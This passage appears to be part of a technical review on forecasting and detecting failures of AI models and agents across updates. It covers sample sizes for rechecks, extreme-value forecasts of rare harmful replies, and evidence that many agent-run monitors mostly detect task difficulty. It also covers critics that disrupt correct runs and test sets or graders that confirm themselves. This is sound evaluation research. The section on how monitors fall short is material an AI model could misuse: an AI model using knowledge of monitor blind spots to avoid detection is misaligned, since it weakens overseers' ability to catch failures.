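Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this on two collections of questions. The first had 37,529 reasoning questions, with results from 14 OpenAI models. They trained the assessor on results from GPT-3.5 and older models, then used it to predict the results of four versions of GPT-4. The second had 4,285 questions, with results from 30 models from various companies, and the new models were from the Claude and Llama families.

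When the new questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, the general assessor was only slightly worse at ranking successes and failures than an assessor fitted to the new model. The fitted assessor needed the new model's results on about 26,000 questions in the first collection and 3,000 in the second, while the general one needed 100. The general assessor also nearly always matched or beat two simpler predictors, one that ignored the new model's results and one that used only those results, so both the old records and the fresh runs were useful. Using more than 100 reference questions helped little, and choosing them at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. The researchers suggest that choosing each question based on the previous answers might work better.

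When the new questions came from other datasets, the results were much worse. In four of the seven tests, at least one of the simpler predictors beat the general assessor, and in most of those four all the methods did poorly. The assessor fitted to the new model also did badly in some tests, despite being fitted to thousands of fresh outcomes. This counts against a simple version of the view that a changed system must be measured afresh. New runs on the wrong inputs may be no better than old records, so the choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of model. The models tested are now old. The description of each question came from a general-purpose text embedding, so better features might transfer further.

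### How many runs a recheck needs

If the owner only wants the new failure rate, they can use the standard error formula given above for repeat runs, √(p(1 − p)/n), to decide how many trials to run. With a failure rate p of 20% and n = 400 trials, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so the observed rate will usually be between 16% and 24%. With a reference set of 100, the standard error is 4 points. At the prices Ge and colleagues report for SWE-bench Verified, 400 coding runs would cost roughly $280 to $400.

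Detecting a change between versions takes more trials, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the failure rate rises from 20% to 25%. With 400 trials of each version, the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, so the owner could easily miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the owner needs about 1,100 trials of each version.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from the mix of inputs that the system will face. Ten runs on each of 40 tasks give a less precise estimate than one run on each of 400 tasks. If repeated runs on a task nearly always give the same result, the standard error is close to that of 40 trials, or about 6 percentage points.

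The owner can use the same runs to test an old failure predictor on the new system. With 80 failures and 320 successes, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 is about 0.03, so the owner could tell if the predictor had become no better than guessing, but not if it had become slightly worse.

For rare failures, the number of failures observed matters more than the number of runs. By the noise formula in the GPT-5.6 report, two samples with 10 flagged replies each could have equal true rates or rates that differ by a factor of about 2. With 100 flagged replies in each sample, that factor shrinks to about 1.3. At 5 incidents per 100,000 replies, collecting 10 flags takes 200,000 replies, so part of the error in the forecasts for rare behaviours is probably noise.

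A test with no failures is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean run of 300 therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but doesn't rule out lower ones. In general, n clean trials rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. Even OpenAI's simulations have a similar limit, as the company doesn't expect them to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

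### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A service that handles millions of requests a day will encounter failures too rare to show up in any test of practical size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of such failures from tests in which none occur. Because a model's replies vary randomly, a request that the model refuses ten times in a row may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They either compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful reply, or estimate it by sampling many replies and counting the harmful ones.

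They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

log(share of requests that score above s) = a·s + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer requests reach higher scores. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of requests. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for s gives

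s = −(log n + b) / a

which is roughly the highest score to expect among n requests. The approach comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events.

Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 test requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth most dangerous has one of 10⁻⁶. A line through these two points implies that the exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, although testing the original 1,000 requests with one reply each would almost certainly have shown no failure. If each of 100,000 requests instead has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the probability of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

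Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, with several Claude models. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including smaller tests, 72% were that close. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

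The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by several orders of magnitude on average. In most of these cases, both the predicted and actual probabilities were tiny, because the main experiments measured the chance of a single exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, any reply with a key piece of information counted as harmful. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the most dangerous request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

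The method extrapolates only to more requests of the same kind. In the experiments, the test requests and the later ones came from the same source, but real attackers adapt to the model, and users find new applications. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, far less than the step from a test set to billions of requests. Because the scores apply to only one model, a new version needs its own test, though a fairly small one.

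In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examine when the straight line can be trusted. They call a model's failures well behaved if the highest scores follow such a line. They show that when failures are well behaved and the test set is large enough to reach the scores where the line holds, the method tends to overestimate risk. This is the safer mistake, and it is consistent with the 34% rate of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found.

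The danger is a rare type of input that the test misses. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, an agent crosses small grids, about 0.15% of which are full of traps. A test on 100 grids has an 86% chance of including none of these, but 2,000 grids in use will include about three. When the test misses them, the line follows the ordinary grids and greatly underestimates how bad the worst result will be. No analysis of the 100 test results could correct this, because they contain no sign of the traps.

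Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast, fine-tuning it with a penalty for forecast errors so that its worst failures become easier to extrapolate from its milder ones. Their first attempts often made models more predictable by making them fail worse, so they block the parts of each update that would raise the risk on a task. In a game in which a language model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60-fold. Ordinary training against leaks reduced it less than 20-fold and prevented leaks about equally well. On the grids, the two kinds of training improved the forecast 14-fold and 15-fold, but the new method did better after a further statistical correction.

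These demonstrations were small, with a main language model of only 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers also created the rare inputs themselves, which gave them training examples of the kind of failure they wanted to make predictable. An owner usually has no such examples. Schwarzer and Niekum also examined real WildChat conversations and found that the shape of the tail varied greatly with the risk they measured and the size of the sample. An owner should therefore check the straight-line forecast against a larger sample for each kind of failure before extending it further.

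## Whether a high score shows knowledge of the task, the model or the run

A good score on fresh outcomes, such as a high AUROC, shows that a predictor works on the current system, but doesn't by itself show why. The predictor may have learned which tasks are hard or where one model is weak, and only the first is likely to stay useful after an update. A monitor, which is a predictor that follows a run in progress, might instead have learned to recognise a run that is going wrong.

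### How AUROC mixes tasks and runs

Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy and half are hard. An agent succeeds 90% of the time on the easy ones and 10% of the time on the hard ones. A predictor that uses only this difficulty label gives every hard task the same high risk score and every easy task the same low one.

Shi and Assunção give an example in which a predictor gets a high AUROC without using any information about the individual run. It scores each run only by whether the task is hard or easy. Hard tasks produce 90% of the failures and easy tasks 90% of the successes, so the predictor ranks 81% of failure-success pairs correctly and ties on the 18% in which both tasks are equally hard. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within a single task, every run has the same score, so all pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.50.

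*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports on an agent that tried to fix two bugs in Django, a web framework, ten times each. It fixed one bug nine times and the other once. Scoring each run by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs but 0.50 within each task.

The pooled AUROC, which uses all the runs together, is a weighted average:

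pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

Here w is the share of failure-success pairs in which both runs are by the same model on the same task. In the Django example, 18 of the 100 pairs are of this kind. The score ranks 81 of the other 82 correctly, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

The weight w shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. In the collections of repeated runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of pairs compared different tasks or different models. At that weight, raising the AUROC within tasks from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled figure if nothing else changed. A predictor that could recognise failing runs would also do better on pairs from different tasks, which would raise its pooled AUROC, but we can't tell from the pooled AUROC whether a predictor has that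 ability.

Many benchmarks record only one attempt per task. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that w is then zero, and the AUROC contains no comparison between two attempts at the same problem. The probe scores in the earlier sections pool different questions, so the same doubt applies to them. Some researchers now report both figures. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), for example, treats the gap between them as the part of the score that comes from ranking problems.

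### Scores that ignore the run

A run-blind baseline is a prediction based only on the task or the model's identity, not on the current run. If it does as well as a monitor, the monitor's score is no evidence that the monitor uses information from the run.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built several such baselines, mostly for coding agents. The main one, a difficulty oracle, scores each run by how often the same model failed the same task in other runs. On 80,036 runs by three Llama-3 models, it had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Published AUROCs for monitors are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

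An owner can't use this oracle on a new task, because it needs earlier runs of that task. A more practical baseline, which used the bug report's text and the project's name, scored only about 0.60 on the same runs. Better descriptions of the task can score much higher. On a collection of runs by 17 models across ten kinds of work, a predictor using the difficulty tier and field that the benchmark's makers had assigned to each task scored 0.826, while one using only the model's identity scored 0.568. Predictors trained on the opening turns of each run scored 0.73 to 0.75 overall, but only 0.50 to 0.54 when comparing runs of the same task.

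Bulut found the same pattern in maths. On 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the model's other attempts at a problem predicted the current attempt's success with an AUROC of 0.873, without using the text of the question or the solution. Published probes that make this kind of prediction score between 0.79 and 0.95. Bulut then rebuilt one of them, which reads a model's hidden states after the model has written only four tokens, and tested it on a smaller reasoning model with 256 attempts per problem.

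| Predictor | Source | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task's other runs | Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Trajectory, after 5 turns | Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Trajectory, after 20 turns | Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Hidden states, after 4 tokens | Bulut | 0.849 | 0.496 |

The first three rows use the same collection of coding runs, although the figures after 20 turns cover only the runs that lasted that long.

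### Early warnings within a task

Other monitors did no better early in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the released system EarlyEval on 67,074 runs by the model Qwen3-Coder. Its pooled AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything, so that score can only reflect the task. After one step, its AUROC within a task was about chance, between 0.49 and 0.52. The researchers also rebuilt Automata, a monitor that reduces each trajectory to a sequence of activity types. Their version matched the published pooled score on complete runs, but scored 0.507 within a task after one turn.

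Part of the success of such monitors can come from tests that leak how long a run will last. Researchers sometimes test a monitor on, say, the first 25% of each run. The length of that portion reveals the run's total length, which nobody knows while the run is under way. Automata scored 0.630 at the 25% point and 0.566 at a fixed number of turns that gave it a similar amount to read.

*Continue or Restart?* gave the monitors more information. At 20,000 tokens, 88% of the runs in its main collection had already run tests and 33% had edited code. A small language model fine-tuned to predict failure still did no better than chance at telling failed from successful attempts at the same task (AUROC 0.50, 95% interval 0.48 to 0.51). Training a simpler predictor only on differences between attempts at the same task didn't help either.

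A model's activations might reveal signs of failure that its visible behaviour doesn't. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes on small models predicted failure with an AUROC of up to 0.86 after the first round of a text-based game. That figure pools different episodes, so the probes may have recognised hard episodes. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' tests on two larger open models, probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.51 within a task over the first ten turns. Probes on the same activations identified the software project almost perfectly, so a probe can easily pick up the task. For one of the two models, the test was precise enough to make a true AUROC above about 0.55 unlikely, but a weaker signal is still possible.

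The agent studies are not fully independent of each other. *Continue or Restart?*, Shi and Assunção's study, and the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues all come from North Carolina State University and share an author, and two use the same 67,074 runs. Bulut's results on maths come from a separate researcher and different data, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one dataset.

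The early turns of a run may also contain little information about whether it will succeed. If success depends on a choice the agent makes at turn 30, a monitor that reads only the first five turns can do little more than estimate the odds.

### What recent coding agents show

Shi and Assunção tested seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which each tried the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once. Their difficulty score for a task is the share of 16 other models that failed it. Among runs still going after 20 steps, this score had an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors trained on trajectories scored about 0.62. Shi and Assunção also tried 18 versions of adding the trajectory predictors to difficulty and the model's identity. In all of them, the change in AUROC was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of 0.02.

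Each model tried each task once, so any two runs of the same task came from different models. Ranking such pairs by the models' overall failure rates scored 0.72, against about 0.60 for the trajectory predictors. When the generally weaker model failed and the stronger one succeeded, the trajectory predictors ranked the pair correctly 68% of the time. In the reverse case, they did so only 42% of the time. A predictor that recognised failing runs would do better than 50% in both cases. The trajectory predictors seem to have learned to recognise each model's style of work, although they weren't given the models' names. If so, their predictions could become less accurate after an update, because a better model might work in a similar style to a weaker one.

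Single attempts can't separate bad luck from a mismatch between a model and a task. Shi and Assunção therefore ran a pilot on older data in which two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, tried each of 522 tasks at least four times. They divided the variation in outcomes by its source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The task | 53% |
| Differences between runs of the same model on the same task | 42% |
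| The combination of model and task | 4.6% |

The large first share supports the view that failure depends mostly on the task. If failure depends on the particular system instead, the third share should be large, because it would include weaknesses specific to one model. Neither view can account for the 42%, which no prediction made before the run can explain.

The third share is small but not just noise. Shi and Assunção used half of the runs to find tasks on which the generally weaker model did better, then checked those tasks in the other half. The reversal recurred 44% of the time, against 19% expected by chance, but on only about 15 of the 522 tasks.

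These shares come from two old models of the same family, tested in one scaffold on one family of benchmarks. Models from the same developer tend to fail on the same tasks, so 4.6% is probably too low for a switch between developers. The shares also depend on which models a study includes. General ability explained almost none of the variation in the pilot, 2.5% among the seven newer models, and about 10% in a more varied group of 23.

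### The oracle gap

If models have different weaknesses, an owner could send each task to the model most likely to solve it. The usual evidence that this would help is the oracle gap, which is the share of tasks that at least one model solves minus the share that the best single model solves.

A gap can arise by chance. Suppose model A solves each task with probability 0.7 and model B, independently, with probability 0.6. At least one of them succeeds on 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88% of tasks, 18 points more than A alone. But A is the better choice for every task, and running A twice would succeed on 91%, so the gap comes from having a second try.

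The best of the seven newer models solved 76.8% of the tasks, and 86.8% were solved by at least one of them, a gap of 10 points. Shi and Assunção used item response theory to simulate models with the same abilities but no special strengths, and the simulations produced gaps just as large. They also trained a router, a program that reads each task's text and picks a model for it. The router beat always using the best model by 0.41 points, with a 95% interval from −1.83 to 2.85. In the pilot, choosing by each model's past record on the same task gained 0.09 points.

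The interval for the router does not rule out a gain of a couple of points, and the router used only simple features of the text. But 45% of all failures were on tasks that none of the seven models solved, so choosing among those single runs could not have fixed them.

Relying on one answer per model can also make the gap unreliable. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the oracle's accuracy for one pair of models ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% depending on which recorded answer the researchers kept. That 2.8-point range is much larger than the estimated gain from choosing the right model for each problem, which was 0.58 points.

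The evidence that models have their own weaknesses is better for general questions. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) collected ten answers from each of nine models to 5,000 questions, and counted a model as right if most of its answers were right. The accuracy of an oracle, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, stayed close to the 82.7% measured with single answers. That is about 14 points above the best router, and luck on a single try explains little of the gap.

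Exploiting those differences is harder. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) reports an oracle gap of 9.7 to 30.7 points on four benchmarks, but the best router that used only the prompt recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of it. As with the text-based assessors on MMLU-Pro, the text of a question may not reveal which model will fail.

### Stopping or retrying a run

Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.5 within a task. If the owner stops a run because the monitor predicts failure, then starts again, the new run is no more likely to succeed than the old one was, and the tokens already used are wasted. The prediction may still correctly reflect that the task is hard, but the owner could have avoided the task before using any tokens.

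*Continue or Restart?* tested this by replaying recorded runs under a limit on total tokens. Restarts guided by a predictor raised the share of tasks solved by up to 1.98 points over the same number of random restarts. Almost all of that gain came from interrupting fewer runs on easy tasks. Choosing which attempt at a given task to stop contributed between −0.11 and 0.24 points. Letting every run continue solved more tasks at lower cost than either kind of restart in 216 of 224 settings.

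To find how good a monitor would need to be, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of varying quality that could stop a run after five turns, and added them to a policy that already chose which tasks to work on. Stopping runs began to help when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. Real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55, far below both thresholds, though the thresholds would differ for other tasks and costs. On the larger Qwen3-Coder collection, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets between 2 and 10 million tokens.

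A warning is also hard to act on if it doesn't indicate the cause. Shi and Assunção distinguish three causes. A hard task calls for giving up or asking a person, a weak model for a stronger one, and a bad run for another try. In the example with easy and hard tasks, 90% of failures are on hard tasks, where a retry works only 10% of the time. A predictor of difficulty flags those failures but misses the ones on easy tasks, where a retry works 90% of the time.

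Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, found a similar problem in maths. They restarted a model's reasoning from many intermediate points to test whether it could still reach the right answer. This let them separate three kinds of failure: problems beyond the model's ability, attempts spoiled by one step, and near misses that could have succeeded until the end. A probe trained on final answers had an AUROC of 0.81. But with an 8-billion-parameter model, it rated 81% of the attempts spoiled by one step and 47% of the near misses as at least 50% likely to be correct. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, ranked those two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so neither probe's score reliably indicates why an attempt failed.

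### How an accurate critic can do harm

An owner can use a warning to correct a run instead of stopping it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a small language model that predicts after each of an agent's actions how likely the run is to fail. When the predicted risk was above 60%, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or added a message advising the agent to reconsider.

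The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't trained on. But when the system undid actions on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the critic cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. GLM-4.7's success rate stayed at 70%, and Qwen-3-8B's fell from 57% to 53%. The AUROC was calculated on steps pooled from only 21 test tasks, so much of the score may reflect task difficulty.

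Whether intervention helps depends on three rates: the share of tasks p that the agent fails when left alone, the share r of those failures that intervention repairs, and the share d of successes that it disrupts. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only when p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. Intervention should therefore help when the failure rate is above 82%, as it was here, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. The best method in the pilot gained 4.7 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best gain was 2.8 points.

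Without intervention, MiniMax failed only 36% of the HotPotQA questions, so on most questions an intervention could only do harm. Its score fell 26 points, so the interventions must have turned at least 41% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

In every disrupted run, the agent would have given the right answer in its first step or two. An alarm at that point led it to abandon the answer and start searching. The search set off more alarms, and the agent either settled on a worse answer or ran out of steps. Asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen-3-8B had the right name immediately, but after three interventions it used up its 18 steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of unanswered questions rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

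False alarms were common despite the high AUROC. In one set of 100 questions, the critic intervened at least three times on 78, although Qwen-3-8B alone would have failed only 42. So at least 36 of the 78 were questions the model would have answered correctly.

Even with perfect knowledge of which runs would fail, undoing actions would have gained only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running the agent twice and always picking the better answer would have gained 7 to 11, though no real judge picks perfectly. Vasudev and colleagues tested only two simple kinds of intervention, and gentler ones might disrupt fewer runs. They suggest measuring p, r and d on about 50 tasks before using a critic, and never intervening in the first two steps. The estimates probably don't carry over to another model or kind of task, so an owner who changes the agent would have to repeat the measurements.

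### Late signals and weaker agents

For some models, evidence about the run builds up as the run goes on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed 63,657 runs by the Llama-3 models that all lasted at least ten turns. AUROC within a task rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder, AUROC stayed near 0.50 for the first 20 turns.

Across 17 models in another collection, failures were easier to detect within a task when the model was weaker. Within-task AUROC had a correlation of −0.66 with model capability. It was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Each model's AUROC is based on only about 60 pairs of runs on average, so the trend is more reliable than the individual values. If the trend holds, a monitor that works on one version of an agent may be worse at detecting failures in a stronger successor.

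Bulut also found some knowledge of the run in maths, but mostly in 3 of 22 problems, all of which the model rarely failed. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning.

The best evidence for monitoring comes from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Its monitor for coding agents raises no alarms during the first 20 steps. The monitor's training includes pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, as well as the share of tests that the agent's unfinished code already passes. With the alarm set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor saved 20.4% of the tokens used by Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the length of the run. Stopping runs early lowered the success rate by about 3 percentage points.

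Wang and colleagues also ran the same monitor on three other models, including Gemini 3 Flash, resetting the alarm threshold for each but not retraining the monitor. It saved between 14.6% and 16.0% of tokens, so it had learned something that wasn't specific to one model. It is less clear how much of that concerned the run, because they report no AUROC within a task. When they removed the recent steps from the monitor's input, the share of failures it caught fell from 58.1% to 44.9% at one setting, but recent steps can also reveal that a task is hard.

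The response to the alarm mattered more. At a looser setting, stopping Qwen3.6-27B and restarting from scratch raised its success rate by only 0.2 points. Giving the new run the option of using the old run's code changes raised it by 5.2 points, from 66.6% to 71.8%, but used 44% more tokens. A run heading for failure can still contain useful work, which an ordinary restart discards.

### Using difficulty to allocate effort

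Knowing only the task is enough for some decisions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured how sure five reasoning models were of each word they wrote. In every comparison, this certainty separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Information about difficulty appeared early in an answer, and the weaker information about correctness appeared mostly near the end. They therefore used early certainty to decide how many answers to generate for a question, and late certainty to weight the votes among those answers. Compared with always taking a majority vote of 256 answers, this used 82.4% less computation and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%.

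Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ranked 500 agentic coding tasks for one model by another model's success rate on each task, divided by the number of tokens the task would use. With a budget of 2 million tokens, working down this list solved about 167 tasks, compared with 53 for taking the tasks in turn and 173 for a policy that knew the true success rates. Part of the advantage came from knowing how many tokens each task would use. The researchers took those numbers from the target model's own runs, so someone without such runs would gain less. However, the two models' success rates on individual tasks had a correlation of 0.86, even though the models came from different developers.

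The old records were less useful in a second test, where more had changed. This test used the Llama-3 runs to guide Qwen3-Coder, which worked in a different scaffold. Qwen3-Coder solved 46 tasks within the budget when the guidance started from Llama-3's success rates, and 53 when the guidance started with no information about the tasks and was updated after each attempt.

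## How a predictor built on one system can confirm itself

A predictor can do very well on the system that supplied its data and still be of little use for another, as happened when Llama-3's runs were used to guide Qwen3-Coder. The extreme case is circularity, where the predictor appears to succeed because its labels, test items or graders come from the system it is meant to judge. Circularity can arise from how difficulty is defined, how test items are chosen, which grader is used, or how people use the predictions.

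### "Hard" defined as "this system failed"

If an owner calls a bug hard whenever the agent fails to fix it, then the claim that the agent fails on hard bugs is true by definition. The circularity is usually less obvious. For example, someone might compute each task's failure rate from all the recorded runs and then test the predictor on some of the same runs.

Suppose agent A failed 200 of 1,000 tasks on one run, and a predictor flags exactly those 200. The table shows how the predictor's AUROC on three tests depends on what caused the failures.

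| Tested on | Failures were pure chance | Failures were A's own fixed weaknesses | Failures came from the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same run of A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A new run of A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A run of an unrelated system | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The first test gives a perfect score whatever the cause, so it provides no evidence about which cause is responsible. A test on a new run of A can rule out pure chance, but only a test on the unrelated system can separate A's weaknesses from the difficulty of the tasks. Real failures have all three causes, so scores on the second and third tests fall between those that single causes would produce.

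The remedy is to estimate difficulty from some systems and test the predictor on others, as Saban did by leaving out one model at a time. The left-out system has to be different from the others, which can be hard to arrange. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A predictor built on one and tested on the other would in effect be tested on the system it was built on. Leaving out whole families of models is therefore safer, as is checking how often the remaining models share wrong answers with the left-out ones.

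### Test sets made of past failures

Developers often collect the inputs that one version got wrong and test the next version on them. Suppose a system fails each of 1,000 items with probability 20%, purely by chance. One run gives about 200 failures. If the developer reruns the same system on those 200 items, it fails only about 40, so its accuracy on them rises from 0% to 80% although nothing has changed. Rerunning it on the 800 items it passed gives about 160 new failures. This is regression to the mean, in which items picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one the next time.

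The size of the effect depends on how much of the failure is chance. An item that fails with probability p on each run enters the set with probability p and then fails again with probability p, so

expected failure rate on the retest = (average of p²) / (average of p)

If p is 0.2 for every item, the retest rate is 0.04 / 0.2, or 20%. If 100 items always fail and the other 900 fail one time in nine, the overall failure rate is still 20%, but the retest rate is about 56%. If the same 200 items fail every time, the retest rate is 100%.

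Running the old version again next to the new one removes this error, but testing only on the old version's failures still favors the new one. Suppose the old version always fails the same 200 of the 1,000 items, and the new version always fails its own 200, picked at random from the same 1,000. The two are equally good overall, but on the old version's failures the new one scores about 80% and the old one scores 0%, however often the owner repeats the test.

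Researchers ran into this second problem when they began, in about 2018, to build harder benchmarks by targeting a chosen model, called the adversary. Some removed the examples that were easy for the adversary, and others paid people to write examples that it got wrong. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the first approach on four datasets, with 18 language models as adversaries. They trained many weak classifiers on the adversary's numerical representations of the examples, removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few such examples remained.

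The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. Filtering hurt the model used as the adversary most. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model fell several places in the ranking in almost every case and never rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the two copies separately, so the filter had found weaknesses that the copies shared rather than the effects of bad luck on one run.

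Test sets that people wrote to fool a particular model showed signs of the same bias. In the later rounds of one such set, ANLI, most models scored at chance, but RoBERTa-large, the model the writers were trying to fool, scored markedly below chance. A lack of skill alone would not explain a score that low.

Selecting items that a system fails also selects items with wrong answer keys. If 2% of the keys are wrong and a system misses 10% of the correctly keyed items, about 17% of its recorded failures come from wrong keys. For a better system that misses 2% of the correctly keyed items, the share is about half. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, stronger adversaries left behind more examples on which human annotators disagreed, though the researchers couldn't tell whether those examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. The high rate of faulty tests that OpenAI found when it audited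 SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern, since the auditors drew their sample from problems that models often failed.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is one of two well-known recent benchmarks that used failure filters. Its makers rejected any question that a leading model answered correctly. The University of Sydney (2026) says this is why the first scores were so far below those on other tests. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that a later model, Gemini 3, scored 48.4%. Much of the rise is surely real progress, but the low starting point came from the filter, so the rise doesn't measure progress on expert questions in general.

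In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) filtered easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They tried each candidate question four times on each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They used the remaining questions to build families of four related prompts, 544 prompts in all. They then tested 18 models, and the best five got between 96% and 98% right on a single try.

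Many of the questions may have entered the set because of a rare error, which could explain why a set built from failures is so easy. A question that every model answers correctly 98% of the time has a 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% chance of producing at least one error in 20 tries. The scores therefore don't show that newer models can answer questions the older ones couldn't. A fair test would compare the newer models with fresh runs of the five models used for filtering. The error rate of 2% to 4% also doesn't predict how often models will fail on easy questions in general, because the filter removed questions that no model got wrong.

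Kelly and colleagues were mainly interested in consistency. The average for the top five models fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right across repeated runs and related prompts. Chance explains some of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But chance probably doesn't explain all of it, because 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception.

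The two problems need different remedies. To remove the effect of chance, an owner can run every item several times, use half of the runs to choose the failures, and score the system on the other half. To compare two versions fairly, the owner also needs a random sample of all the inputs. The lack of such a sample may help explain why OpenAI's challenging prompts, drawn from earlier models' misbehaviour, predicted changes between models less well than replayed ordinary conversations did.

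### Graders that share the target's mistakes

A grader that would itself name Sydney as the capital of Australia will pass a target system that makes the same mistake. A failure predictor built on a related model may also rate that answer as safe, and the prediction will then look correct when checked against the grader's label.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 60 of those repeat a mistake that the grader and the predictor share. The predictor flags the other 240 and nothing else. Its AUROC is a perfect 1 when measured against the grader's labels, but 0.90 against the truth. Nobody looking through the records would find the 60 missed failures, because the grader has marked them as passes.

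Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. For 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% among the models that failed a question. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, even to people.

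*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also shows that a model that graded others by comparing their answers with its own overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A grader that worked for the old version of a system may therefore record false failures for a better successor.

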